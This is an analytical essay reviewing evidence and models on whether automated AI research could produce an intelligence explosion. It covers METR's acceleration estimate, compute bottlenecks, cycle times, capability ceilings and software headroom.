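The best evidence on acceleration inside a laboratory comes from a METR study done after the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. From August to October 2026, a small team examined Anthropic's internal benchmark results, computing, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

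*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

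METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

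Outsiders can't check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

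If AI has doubled the pace of progress as a whole, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the result:

- Capability depends on both algorithms and training computing. If computing grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
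- Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
- Several months of faster progress have already used up easier discoveries, so keeping up the pace now takes more, maybe 10 times.

Anthropic staff informally report about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's answer. The match with the "nearly twelvefold" needed for self-sustaining acceleration in the earlier calculation means little, because that figure was for a model 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the staff were describing newer internal models. The required multiple rises with the score, and at 20 points it would be about 22-fold.

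A doubled pace also doesn't show that r is above 1, because a one-off jump in research labour would speed up progress for a while too. To tell the two apart, METR would need to see whether the pace keeps rising by more than growth in staff and chips can explain. Still, the finding makes the 9% average look dated. The finding is based on how fast models improved, not how fast engineers feel they are working, and it covers the period when AI's help seems to have grown most.

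### Dependence on growing scale

All these estimates of r come from years when computing was growing quickly, and some of the software progress may have depended on that growth. Gundlach and colleagues argued this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). According to Cunningham and colleagues, the paper found that algorithms for pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from text, improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. At those rates, efficiency doubles every 9 months at the largest scales and every 20 or 21 months at small ones.

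Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case, in which capability equals the amount of computing multiplied by either algorithm quality or the amount of computing, whichever is smaller. Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of computing. Raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising it from 100 to a million then adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips, even if a superhuman AI researcher designs the algorithms.

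Real progress is surely less lopsided, but even the measured difference greatly affects the threshold. If efficiency grew by 1.5-fold a year while effort tripled, r would be about 0.37, and each index point would have to raise research effort by 42%, not 15%. The objection also undermines the figure of 6.5 points, because that figure comes from the effect of adding computing, and better algorithms might have a different effect.

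In reply, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories may have discovered methods suited to large scale because they expected to have more computing power. A company that will soon have three times as many chips has little reason to look for the best way to use its current ones. An AI with a fixed supply would have a strong reason to look, and academic laboratories already do so to some extent. If so, progress at small scale has been slow partly because laboratories had little interest in it, and the 42% figure is too pessimistic.

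This reply only partly answers the objection. Forethought points out that each increase in scale may have given researchers a new set of easy discoveries, and a laboratory with fixed hardware would get no more of these. This would probably make r lower than the historical estimates, but nobody knows by how much.

### The limits of local measurement

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that measurements over a limited range can't settle whether growth has a vertical asymptote. This objection would apply even to a perfect estimate of recent returns. Suppose a measure of intelligence grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the rate keeps rising by ten points a month, the measure never reaches an asymptote, even though its growth looks explosive.

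By the same argument, the current gap between 9% and the 15% threshold doesn't rule out an explosion, since a few better models could close it. Ord also stresses that growth near the threshold is extremely sensitive to small differences, while measurements of AI are rough. Estimates of r run from 0.8 to 2.4, a range too wide to show whether AI is above or below the threshold.

The choice of scale also affects whether progress looks steady or exponential. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The threshold calculation mostly avoids this problem. If Epoch doubled the number of points in its index, a given gain in efficiency would add twice as many points, but each point would be worth half as much to research,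 so the answer would stay the same.

Ord's argument is sound, but it matters less for the speed of takeoff than for whether there is an asymptote. A government or laboratory mainly needs to know whether the next few doublings will come faster than the last few, and local measurements help answer that if returns change slowly. Ord suggests also tracking how returns change over time, and warns that AI research could become dangerously fast without an explosion. If AI made everything ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

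### Experiments that would narrow the estimates

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing data, and that experiments would now teach them more. They want to know how much past progress came from better training data rather than better algorithms. A team could test this by training models with old methods on new data and with new methods on old data. If better training data explained most of the gains, a takeoff driven by software alone would look less likely.

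They also propose randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how many useful improvements each group finds. Related experiments would check whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could learn a lot from small runs. But checking a method at the frontier takes a frontier training run, which very few organisations can afford.

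Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions, such as replacing the human teams with AI agents. Laboratories could spend even less by asking their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. They could also publish the share of their research spending that goes to running AI.

None of these would directly measure how much one more index point adds to research, which is the weakest part of the threshold calculation. Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial of the benefit from extra capability. If the trial compared models one point apart, it would have to distinguish a 9% productivity gain from a 15% one. That would require far more precision than METR's first trial, whose confidence interval was 37 percentage points wide. Comparing models five points apart would be much easier, because the better model would have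 to raise productivity by about 116% to meet the threshold, while the current estimate implies 54%. It might be harder to find researchers willing to spend months working with the worse model.

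## Limits on how fast each round of improvement can go

Progress accelerates in Jones's equation whenever r is above 1, but the equation leaves out the chips and waiting time that research requires. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate how fast progress could be without these limits. They start with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months and, using past estimates from three fields of AI research, assume each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. In this calculation, progress is ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half, and the ninth doubling takes about two weeks.

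But training a frontier model can take three months or more, experiments need chips, and a laboratory can only do so much research in parallel. Any of these limits could keep progress well below that pace, even if r is above 1.

### Chips for experiments

Researchers mostly find out whether an idea in AI works by trying it, which takes computing power. If a laboratory has a fixed number of chips, a million AIs doing research may have to wait for them. How much this slows progress depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, for example by picking better ideas or catching a bug before a run starts.

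The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ, here between labour and computing rather than between research tasks. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising laboratory increases its computing per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. Labour and computing are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At zero, more of one is useless without more of the other.

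Economists often build this into a "constant elasticity of substitution" (CES) production function:

F = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

F is effective research effort, K is the computing available for experiments, L is labour (human or AI), and α is the weight on computing. The exponent ρ (rho) is 1 − 1/σ, so it is negative when labour and computing are complements.

If today's computing (K) and labour (L) each count as 1, F also equals 1. If L then grows while K stays at 1, and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and only the computing term is left. With equal weights, F can therefore never exceed 0.5^(1/ρ). If ρ is −0.4, this limit is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7.

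| AI labour compared with today | Research effort, ρ = −0.4 | Research effort, ρ = −0.2 | Research effort, ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | unlimited |

The value of −0.4 comes from a study of American manufacturing. Epoch AI used it to argue that a takeoff driven by software alone would soon stall. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reconstructs that argument with the formula above, treating F as the speed of software progress. With those numbers, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by less than a factor of six.

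The thousandfold row is probably the one to look at first. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) a day. An AI agent uses very roughly half a million tokens on a task that takes a human researcher a day. The chips could therefore run about 20 million AI researchers, if expert-level systems need no more computing power than today's. The leading companies employ thousands of people. With a thousand times as much labour, the speed-up is fivefold if ρ is −0.4 and thirtyfold if ρ is zero.

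The ceiling depends as much on the weights as on ρ. For ρ = −0.4, Ho and Whitfill's weight of two thirds for computing lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.8, while a weight of one quarter raises it to 32.

A ceiling on effort caps the rate of progress and also makes it fall over time, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Suppose λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, so that r is 1.6, well above 1. If effort is capped at 5.7 times its original level, progress is at first only four times as fast, because some of the effort is duplicated. Each doubling of efficiency then cuts the percentage growth rate by 29%. After four doublings, software is 16 times as efficient but is improving at its original rate again, even with unlimited labour.

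This is why σ can matter more than r. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if σ is above 1, the familiar condition, r above 1, is enough for an explosion. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

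When σ is exactly 1 (or ρ = 0), there is no ceiling, but fixed computing still weakens the feedback loop because labour is the only research input that grows. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* finds that this cuts the effective returns about threefold. If computing's share of research effort is two thirds, r would have to be above 3 for progress to accelerate.

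### Two estimates of how well labour replaces computing

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory trying to keep costs down will use more of it per employee, and the size of the increase shows how easily computing and employees can replace each other. In their data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. This gave an estimate for σ of 2.58, which implies that a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion.

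As models grow, an experiment at a realistic scale needs more chips, so a laboratory with twice the computing may not be able to run twice as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced computing with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, which they assumed was proportional to research computing divided by training computing. Their new estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

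The two answers differ because a unit of computing got cheaper, while the cost of a frontier experiment rose even faster than wages. Over the same years, wages fell as a share of spending. If the relevant price is that of a unit of computing, laboratories were moving money towards something that was getting cheaper and substituting it for people. If it is the price of a frontier experiment, they were spending more and more on something that was getting more expensive, apparently because they couldn't do without it.

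More efficient algorithms let experiments use less compute, but they reduce the compute needed for full-sized training runs in the same proportion, so the ratio between the two doesn't change. A laboratory that could learn from experiments at a thousandth of full size would get a thousand times as many useful experiments, but the number wouldn't keep growing if that fraction stayed the same. For it to keep growing, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from ever smaller tests.

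Neither estimate deserves much weight, and Whitfill and Wu are cautious about both. They had only 27 observations, one for each company and year. They also lacked figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training in every year, as a press report said OpenAI did in 2024. This weakens the frontier version most, because it amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed. If the more optimistic version were correctly specified, adding training computing to the regression should not have changed σ, but σ fell from 2.58 to roughly zero. Laboratories also bought chips because bigger models worked better, which can look like substitution in the data even if chips replaced none of the researchers' work.

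### Why the ceiling may be higher

Forethought thinks manufacturing is a bad guide to AI research. Economists' estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100 times today's speed. But those studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, and a takeoff could change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Forethought cites, the median guess was that a lab would progress six times as fast if everyone in it were as good as its best employee instead of its median one.

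Estimates over longer periods put ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whatever they have plenty of. A car factory might need decades to do this, but Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise a research programme in days or weeks. They could move to smaller experiments, stop unpromising runs early, or work on methods that need little computing, and only one of these approaches would have to work.

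Forethought replies that if frontier experiments were a real bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade. Training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments, yet progress didn't slow. This is the best evidence on the optimistic side, but it isn't conclusive. The number of researchers grew over the same years, and each jump in scale brought a new set of easy discoveries. Either could have made up for the shortage of experiments.

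If the CES formula can't be trusted at a thousand times today's labour, it can't support a high ceiling any more than a low one. Forethought relies instead on judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers. It finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, so it thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. It gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. It also considers returns "comfortably" good enough for an explosion if ρ is zero. That seems too strong, since its own range for r on fixed hardware was 0.5 to 2.

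Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* forecasts that in the first year after AI takes over the research, progress could easily average more than 3 times its recent pace and might exceed 10 times, but would not reach 30 times without a major change of paradigm. These multiples cover all AI progress, including the part that comes from more computing, so fitting three years of progress into one would take six years' worth of software progress. A ceiling of 5.7 on software progress would therefore rule out even the threefold pace that Forethought thinks could easily be exceeded.

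Models that leave out experiments tend to overestimate acceleration. For example, when Tadepalli randomly varied his uncertain inputs, 49% of simulations produced self-sustaining acceleration, but his model explicitly omits the computing power needed for experiments and training.

### Dividing up the work

Even with plenty of chips, a laboratory may be unable to use all its AI researchers at once. Trammell considers three cases, which depend on how fast parallelization technology improves. To compare them, suppose λ is 0.8, β is 0.5, the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, and the capacity for parallel work is already no greater than the supply of labour.

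| Rise in parallel capacity for each 1% rise in efficiency | Result | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Explosion at the usual speed | 28 months |
| 0.8% | Slower explosion | 40 months |
| 0.625% | Steady exponential growth | 60 months |

Below 0.625%, growth slows down, although r is 1.6 throughout.

A laboratory could not get enough chips to try every possible model at once and keep the best. Trammell gives the example of a model with 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), each of which can take only two values. Storing every possible version of it would take a structure so big that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

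Laboratories therefore have to search, and some steps in a search depend on earlier ones. Training is partly a chain of computations in which each step needs the result of the one before. Extra chips let a laboratory run more of these chains at once, but only faster chips or better methods make a single chain finish sooner. If a ten-day experiment contains two days of steps that must happen in order, adding chips or agents can't shorten it to less than two days.

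Coordination is the other difficulty, though Trammell expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied in their thinking than human teams, which would reduce duplicated work.

We don't know how quickly parallel capacity will grow. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter constraint, so historical data show little of the other constraint's effect. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested these growth models on technologies improving by a few percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

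### Cycle time

Jones's equation also leaves out the time that improvements take to feed back into research. A laboratory builds a system, uses it for research and puts the results into the next system. The cycle time is how long one such round takes. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls this the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can reach a vertical asymptote.

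Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds. AI capability reaches an asymptote if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total.
- Capability eventually passes every finite level if the rounds continue forever.

Each round of improvement adds a finite amount of capability, so a finite number of rounds can't make capability infinite, however large the gains. Capability can approach an asymptote at some date only if infinitely many rounds fit before that date, which requires the rounds to get shorter fast enough.

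In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, published a model that meets both conditions. He imagined AI taking over the work of doubling the speed of computers. Each doubling makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so the next one takes them half as long. If the first takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third half a year, and all of them together take 4 years. If the doublings instead took 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, their total time would grow without limit, so there would be no asymptote.

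Ord uses two extreme cases to show how sharp this boundary is. In one, the nth round takes 1/n as long as the first and each round multiplies capability A by 2^A, but there is no asymptote. In the other, rounds shorten slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and this produces an asymptote even though the nth round adds only 1/n to capability.

However, these results rank the two cases in the wrong order of danger. If the first round takes a year and A starts at 1, A grows to a number more than 600 digits long after about two years in the case without an asymptote. In the case with one, A is still below 10 after seven years and takes about a century to grow that large.

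In practice, Ord's theorem is useful for showing what happens when rounds can't get any shorter. Suppose each round doubles capability, the first takes 8 months, and each later round takes half as long as the one before until rounds reach a minimum length.

| Shortest possible round | Capability after 24 months |
|---|---|
| No floor | Infinite after 16 months |
| 1 month | About 8,000 times the start |
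| 3 months | 64 times the start |
| 8 months | 8 times the start |

If each round of improvement takes at least a month, growth accelerates for the first 15 months and then becomes exponential, doubling every month. Ord finds it plausible that growth would start at human speed, accelerate as AI shortens the rounds, and then continue as a fast exponential at machine speed until capability nears whatever ceiling it has.

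However, the exponential phase depends on each round improving AI by the same proportion. With r above 1 in Jones's model, a better AI achieves more in the same three months, so the gains per round would grow and progress would keep accelerating, though without an asymptote. For growth to stay exponential, something else has to limit what one round can achieve, and a shortage of experiments could do that.

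Cycle time is also easy to confuse with doubling time. If a three-month round makes AI eight times as capable, capability doubles every month on average, but improvements still feed back only four times a year. So falling doubling times don't show that rounds are getting shorter. Ord suggests requiring frontier laboratories to report their cycle times.

### How long training takes

The feedback loops that could improve AI vary widely in how long each cycle takes. According to Ord, an AI can redesign its own scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work) in seconds, while a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades to develop. The fast loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they would probably run out of improvements soon if nothing else changed. Pretraining has a larger effect on research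 ability, but it takes months.

Forethought's report on automating AI research suggests that laboratories could get around this by relying more on scaffolding, prompting and short bouts of fine-tuning, or by finding ways to modify parts of an existing model without retraining it. Chan and colleagues also mention improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, but they know of no direct evidence on how far such methods can go.

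Laboratories could also make training faster. Suppose a run takes two months and better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. A laboratory could use a factor of 3 to shorten the run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful model. Forethought reasons that if each run is somewhat faster than the last, training times could eventually approach zero. By Ord's theorem, making each run somewhat faster isn't enough to produce an asymptote. Cutting every run to a third of the last one would be enough, because runs of 60 days, 20 days, about a week and so on add up to 90 days.

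The length of a training run is also partly a choice. Companies weigh finishing early against the benefit of training for longer, and in a fast takeoff a model that took three months to train might be out of date by the time it was finished. Stopping after one month on the same chips would use a third of the computing. On Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 6.5 index points for each 2.7-fold change in computing, that would lower the model's score by about 7 points, nearly half the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. A laboratory could accept that loss once, but repeated cuts would soon cancel the gains from better algorithms.

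Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. That seems right for the first few rounds, when cutting a run from months to weeks takes a plausible amount of progress. But if laboratories kept dividing their gains as in the thirtyfold example, cutting a two-month run to one day would take a roughly 300,000-fold efficiency gain, or about 18 doublings. Nobody knows whether software efficiency can double that many more times.

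## Where returns to self-improvement level off

Self-improvement must eventually reach a ceiling, whatever the value of r. If software efficiency can double only ten more times, AI can become at most about a thousand times as efficient, and training runs will never shrink from two months to a day in the way just described.

A ceiling on capability is different from a limit on how fast it grows. An AI whose capability can't double more than once a month, perhaps because its research cycles can't get any shorter, could still improve about 4,000-fold in a year, whereas an AI with only two doublings left will stop at four times its starting level, however quickly it gets there. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) derives limits on the speed of growth from a data centre's power, cooling and bandwidth. Such limits can rule out capability becoming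 infinite in a finite time, but they still allow a lot of growth.

The simplest equation with a ceiling is the logistic, dA/dt = k × A × (1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling. When A is ten doublings below K, it grows at 99.9% of its original percentage rate. At three doublings below, it still grows at 88% of that rate, and at one doubling below, 50%. If AI capability followed this curve, its growth rate would give almost no warning of the ceiling until the last few doublings. Other curves slow down much earlier.

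### What could set the ceiling

Ord lists six possible ceilings in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, would lose some games from a bad enough position, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems. Below that is the most intelligence that available resources can support. The galaxy has about 200 billion stars, but expansion beyond the solar system would be slow.

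Today's technology may impose lower limits. The best possible silicon chip could be far less powerful than physics allows, and the best possible neural network could perform far worse than the best algorithm using the same amount of computing. Training data may also lack information that an AI needs, especially knowledge that people never put into words. Progress may even stall before reaching any of these limits because of some weakness in the AI that started the process.

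The speed of takeoff depends on how long each ceiling takes to lift. A new kind of chip needs new factories, so a takeoff lasting months would probably have to stay under the existing hardware ceiling. A new algorithm could lift the software ceiling in the time it takes to train a model. The data ceiling falls somewhere in between. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They think filtering pretraining text gives a one-time boost, but AI could help create new material and exercises for later training.

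Ord also points out that different takeoffs may end at different levels. Real takeoffs may therefore never produce the perfectly rational or all-knowing final AI assumed in some arguments.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models what happens as AI approaches a fixed ceiling. He borrows an idea from epidemics, where an outbreak grows if each case causes more than one new case. His reproduction number for AI research is

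R = χ × a / h

Here a is how strongly an increase in AI capability would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way, and χ (chi) is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment. The hardening rate, h, is how quickly further research gets harder as capability rises. (Burtsev writes h as σ, the symbol used above for the elasticity of substitution.) If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles. If R is below 1, the effects of a small improvement die away.

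Capability, x, is measured on a logarithmic scale, so a steady rise in x is exponential progress. This makes R above 1 nearly equivalent to self-sustaining acceleration.

Burtsev measures capability, x, on a scale from 0 today to 1 at the ceiling. In his main scenarios h is 2/(1 − x), which is 2 today, 4 halfway to the ceiling and 200 at x = 0.99. Since h grows without limit but the feedback is bounded, R must fall below 1 before AI reaches the ceiling, however strong the feedback is.

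He then places artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 0.5 and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 0.8 and varies only the strength of the feedback. The last column of the table follows from his formulas.

| Feedback, a | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years from AGI to ASI | Capability at which R is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 96 | 72 | never |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 | never |
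| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 | 0 to 0.67 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 | 0 to 0.87 |

Every row has the same ceiling, yet the time from AGI to ASI ranges from less than six months to 72 years. A low ceiling therefore doesn't guarantee a gradual takeoff if superintelligence lies below it.

In the middle row, R drops below 1 before AI reaches AGI, so progress is slowing all the way from AGI to ASI. That stage still takes a sixth as long as it would without feedback, because better AI keeps helping with research after the acceleration ends. By Burtsev's equations, that help makes research about 3.5 times as fast at AGI and almost 9 times as fast at ASI.

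Burtsev chose these scenario values to produce different kinds of trajectory, not as forecasts. He says that no direct measurements determine the feedback, how research gets harder or how χ rises. The 24 years in the top row come from assuming that AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, in line with surveys of experts.

The 72 years also depend heavily on his choice of ceiling. Without feedback, his equation is dx/dt = (1 − x)²/24, so progress at ASI is only 4% as fast as today. If the ceiling were 2 instead of 1, with the same starting speed and thresholds, the passage would take 16 years. The table is good evidence that feedback can matter enormously under a fixed ceiling, but it isn't evidence of how long takeoff will last.

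### How new methods restart growth

Burtsev's ceiling applies to one set of research methods, and a new architecture or training method could raise it. Suppose a is 6 and AI has reached 0.8, where R is 0.6 and progress is slowing. If a discovery raises the ceiling from 1 to 1.5, the hardening rate falls from 10 to about 2.9 and R rises to 2.1. Growth then accelerates again until AI nears the new ceiling. A takeoff could therefore happen in several bursts, with slower periods between them.

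Gundlach and colleagues estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that replacing the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the transformer that language models use today accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains they measured at 2023 levels of computing, on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from better balancing the size of a model with the amount of data it learns from. Improvements that worked equally well at every scale together raised efficiency less than tenfold. This suggests that further progress may also depend more on new architectures than on refining the current one.

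Whether AI can find such methods by itself is less clear. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that tried to improve a neural network's design. Its first six ideas produced most of the gains in the project's first phase, and seven more produced small ones. It then tried 29 more variations, few of which helped and none by much. The agent didn't detect that it had exhausted the kind of change it was making. Progress resumed after a person widened the range of changes it could make.

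That was one agent, and its successors may do better. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) warns that almost every such result describes a model that developers have since replaced, and recommends that researchers repeat the test on each new model.

### How much headroom software has

Forethought has made the most detailed estimate of how much room for improvement would remain once AI could do all AI research. It compares AI with human learning in two steps.

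The first step is to estimate how much less efficiently AI will learn than people. A human brain performs roughly 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime. If the first AI to take over the research takes 10^28 operations to train, it learns 10,000 times less efficiently than a person. Forethought estimates that this gap will be between 100-fold and a million-fold.

The second step asks how much better than human learning software could get.

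| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for a network of a given size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| More time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
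| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying these guesses gives a gain of about 7,000-fold to 100 trillion-fold. Forethought cuts the top figure to 10 billion-fold because it looks extreme and some rows may overlap. Adding the two steps gives total headroom of 6 to 16 powers of ten, or about 20 to 53 doublings. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate that algorithms now become about six times as efficient each year. At that pace, using up the headroom would take 8 to 21 years.

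The first step depends almost entirely on how much compute training is assumed to take. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, compares the same figure for human learning with an older median estimate of 10^36 operations for training human-level AI, which makes the gap a trillion-fold instead of 10,000-fold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the gap for current language models at very roughly 100,000-fold.

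The comparison also leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain. Forethought mentions that the human genome can hold no more than about a billion bits, so the brain's inherited learning algorithm must be fairly compact. But even a compact algorithm can take a very long search to find, and the 10^24 operations don't include any of evolution's search.

The largest item in the table is also one of the least certain. Under a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, a language model should be trained on about 20 pieces of text for each adjustable number in it. The brain has about 10^14 synapses and, at one data point a second for 30 years, receives about 10^9 data points. Under the rule, it would need about two million times as many data points. Forethought calculates that a smaller network trained on more data could match the brain with about 30,000 times less computing. But nobody knows whether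 brains follow this rule, and Forethought says the best ratio for a brain could be completely different. A second of sight and sound may also contain far more than one data point. Without this item, the others still multiply to between 700-fold and almost a billion-fold, which would leave large headroom, but they are guesses too.

The computing needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell about 700-fold by 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Even the bottom of Forethought's range is more than a thousand times that, which is a reason for caution about its estimate. But the two figures measure different things. The 700-fold gain is in reaching the same standard with less computing, which must run out fairly soon because any given ability needs some minimum of computing. Forethought estimates the room for doing more with the same computing, where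 the limit could be much further off.

*GATE* uses a maximum gain of 100,000-fold from 2025, or about 17 doublings, and calls the number highly speculative. This maximum is below Forethought's minimum, even though it counts from an earlier date. One argument for the figure is that efficiency has risen about 10,000-fold since 2014 and has a better than even chance of rising that much again.

Both estimates could be too high for a laboratory whose supply of chips has stopped growing, because some of the remaining gains from better algorithms may become available only as computing grows. Gundlach and colleagues found that at small scales, such as 10^16 operations, a decade of better algorithms may have raised efficiency only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold they attribute to a decade of better hardware. Algorithms have helped much more at far larger scales, which is where a frontier laboratory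 would be stuck.

The distance to the ceiling also matters less if returns start falling early. Forethought assumes that r drops by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. Acceleration then ends once AI has used up a fraction 1 − 1/r of the headroom, where r is the starting value. With Forethought's median r of 1.2, acceleration ends a sixth of the way to the ceiling, after one to three powers of ten of improvement. With r at 2.4, it ends 58% of the way there. Under this assumption, doubling the starting r extends the acceleration more than doubling the headroom would. But Forethought says the assumption could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might hold up until the last power of ten before the ceiling, or collapse early because further gains need enormous experiments.

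### Growth spurts

Progress can also level off long before software as a whole nears its limit if AI is good at improving only some parts of it. The "growth spurts" that Cunningham and colleagues describe can end because the other parts become the bottleneck, as in the earlier example of two processes that each use half the computing. They can also end because the parts AI is improving have little room for improvement.

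One example is a kernel, a piece of code that carries out a basic operation on a chip. If a kernel already uses the chip at 50% efficiency, even a superhuman programmer can't make it more than twice as fast, though it would reach that limit sooner than a human would. Raising efficiency to 75% makes the kernel 1.5 times as fast, and raising it to 90% makes it 1.8 times as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making models run faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing new architectures. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about how much the transformer contributed to training efficiency, AI may currently be best at the kinds of work that have contributed least to it. Early gains from automated research would then be a poor guide to how long acceleration could last.

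### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. An AI agent picks quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower branches. People are slower but can reach the whole tree. The share of apples left is

q × e^(−H − G) + (1 − q) × e^(−H)

where q is the share within the agent's reach, and H and G are the efforts of people and agents, scaled by how fast each finds apples.

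Suppose possible improvements are apples on a tree, and an agent can reach 40% of them. Even with unlimited effort, it leaves the other 60%. If people have already picked half of the apples at every height, unlimited agents can only reduce the remainder from 50% to 30%. After that, running the agent again achieves almost nothing. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that the improvements agents could find in March 2026 were worth between a week and a month of professional work, but two runs would not be worth twice that.

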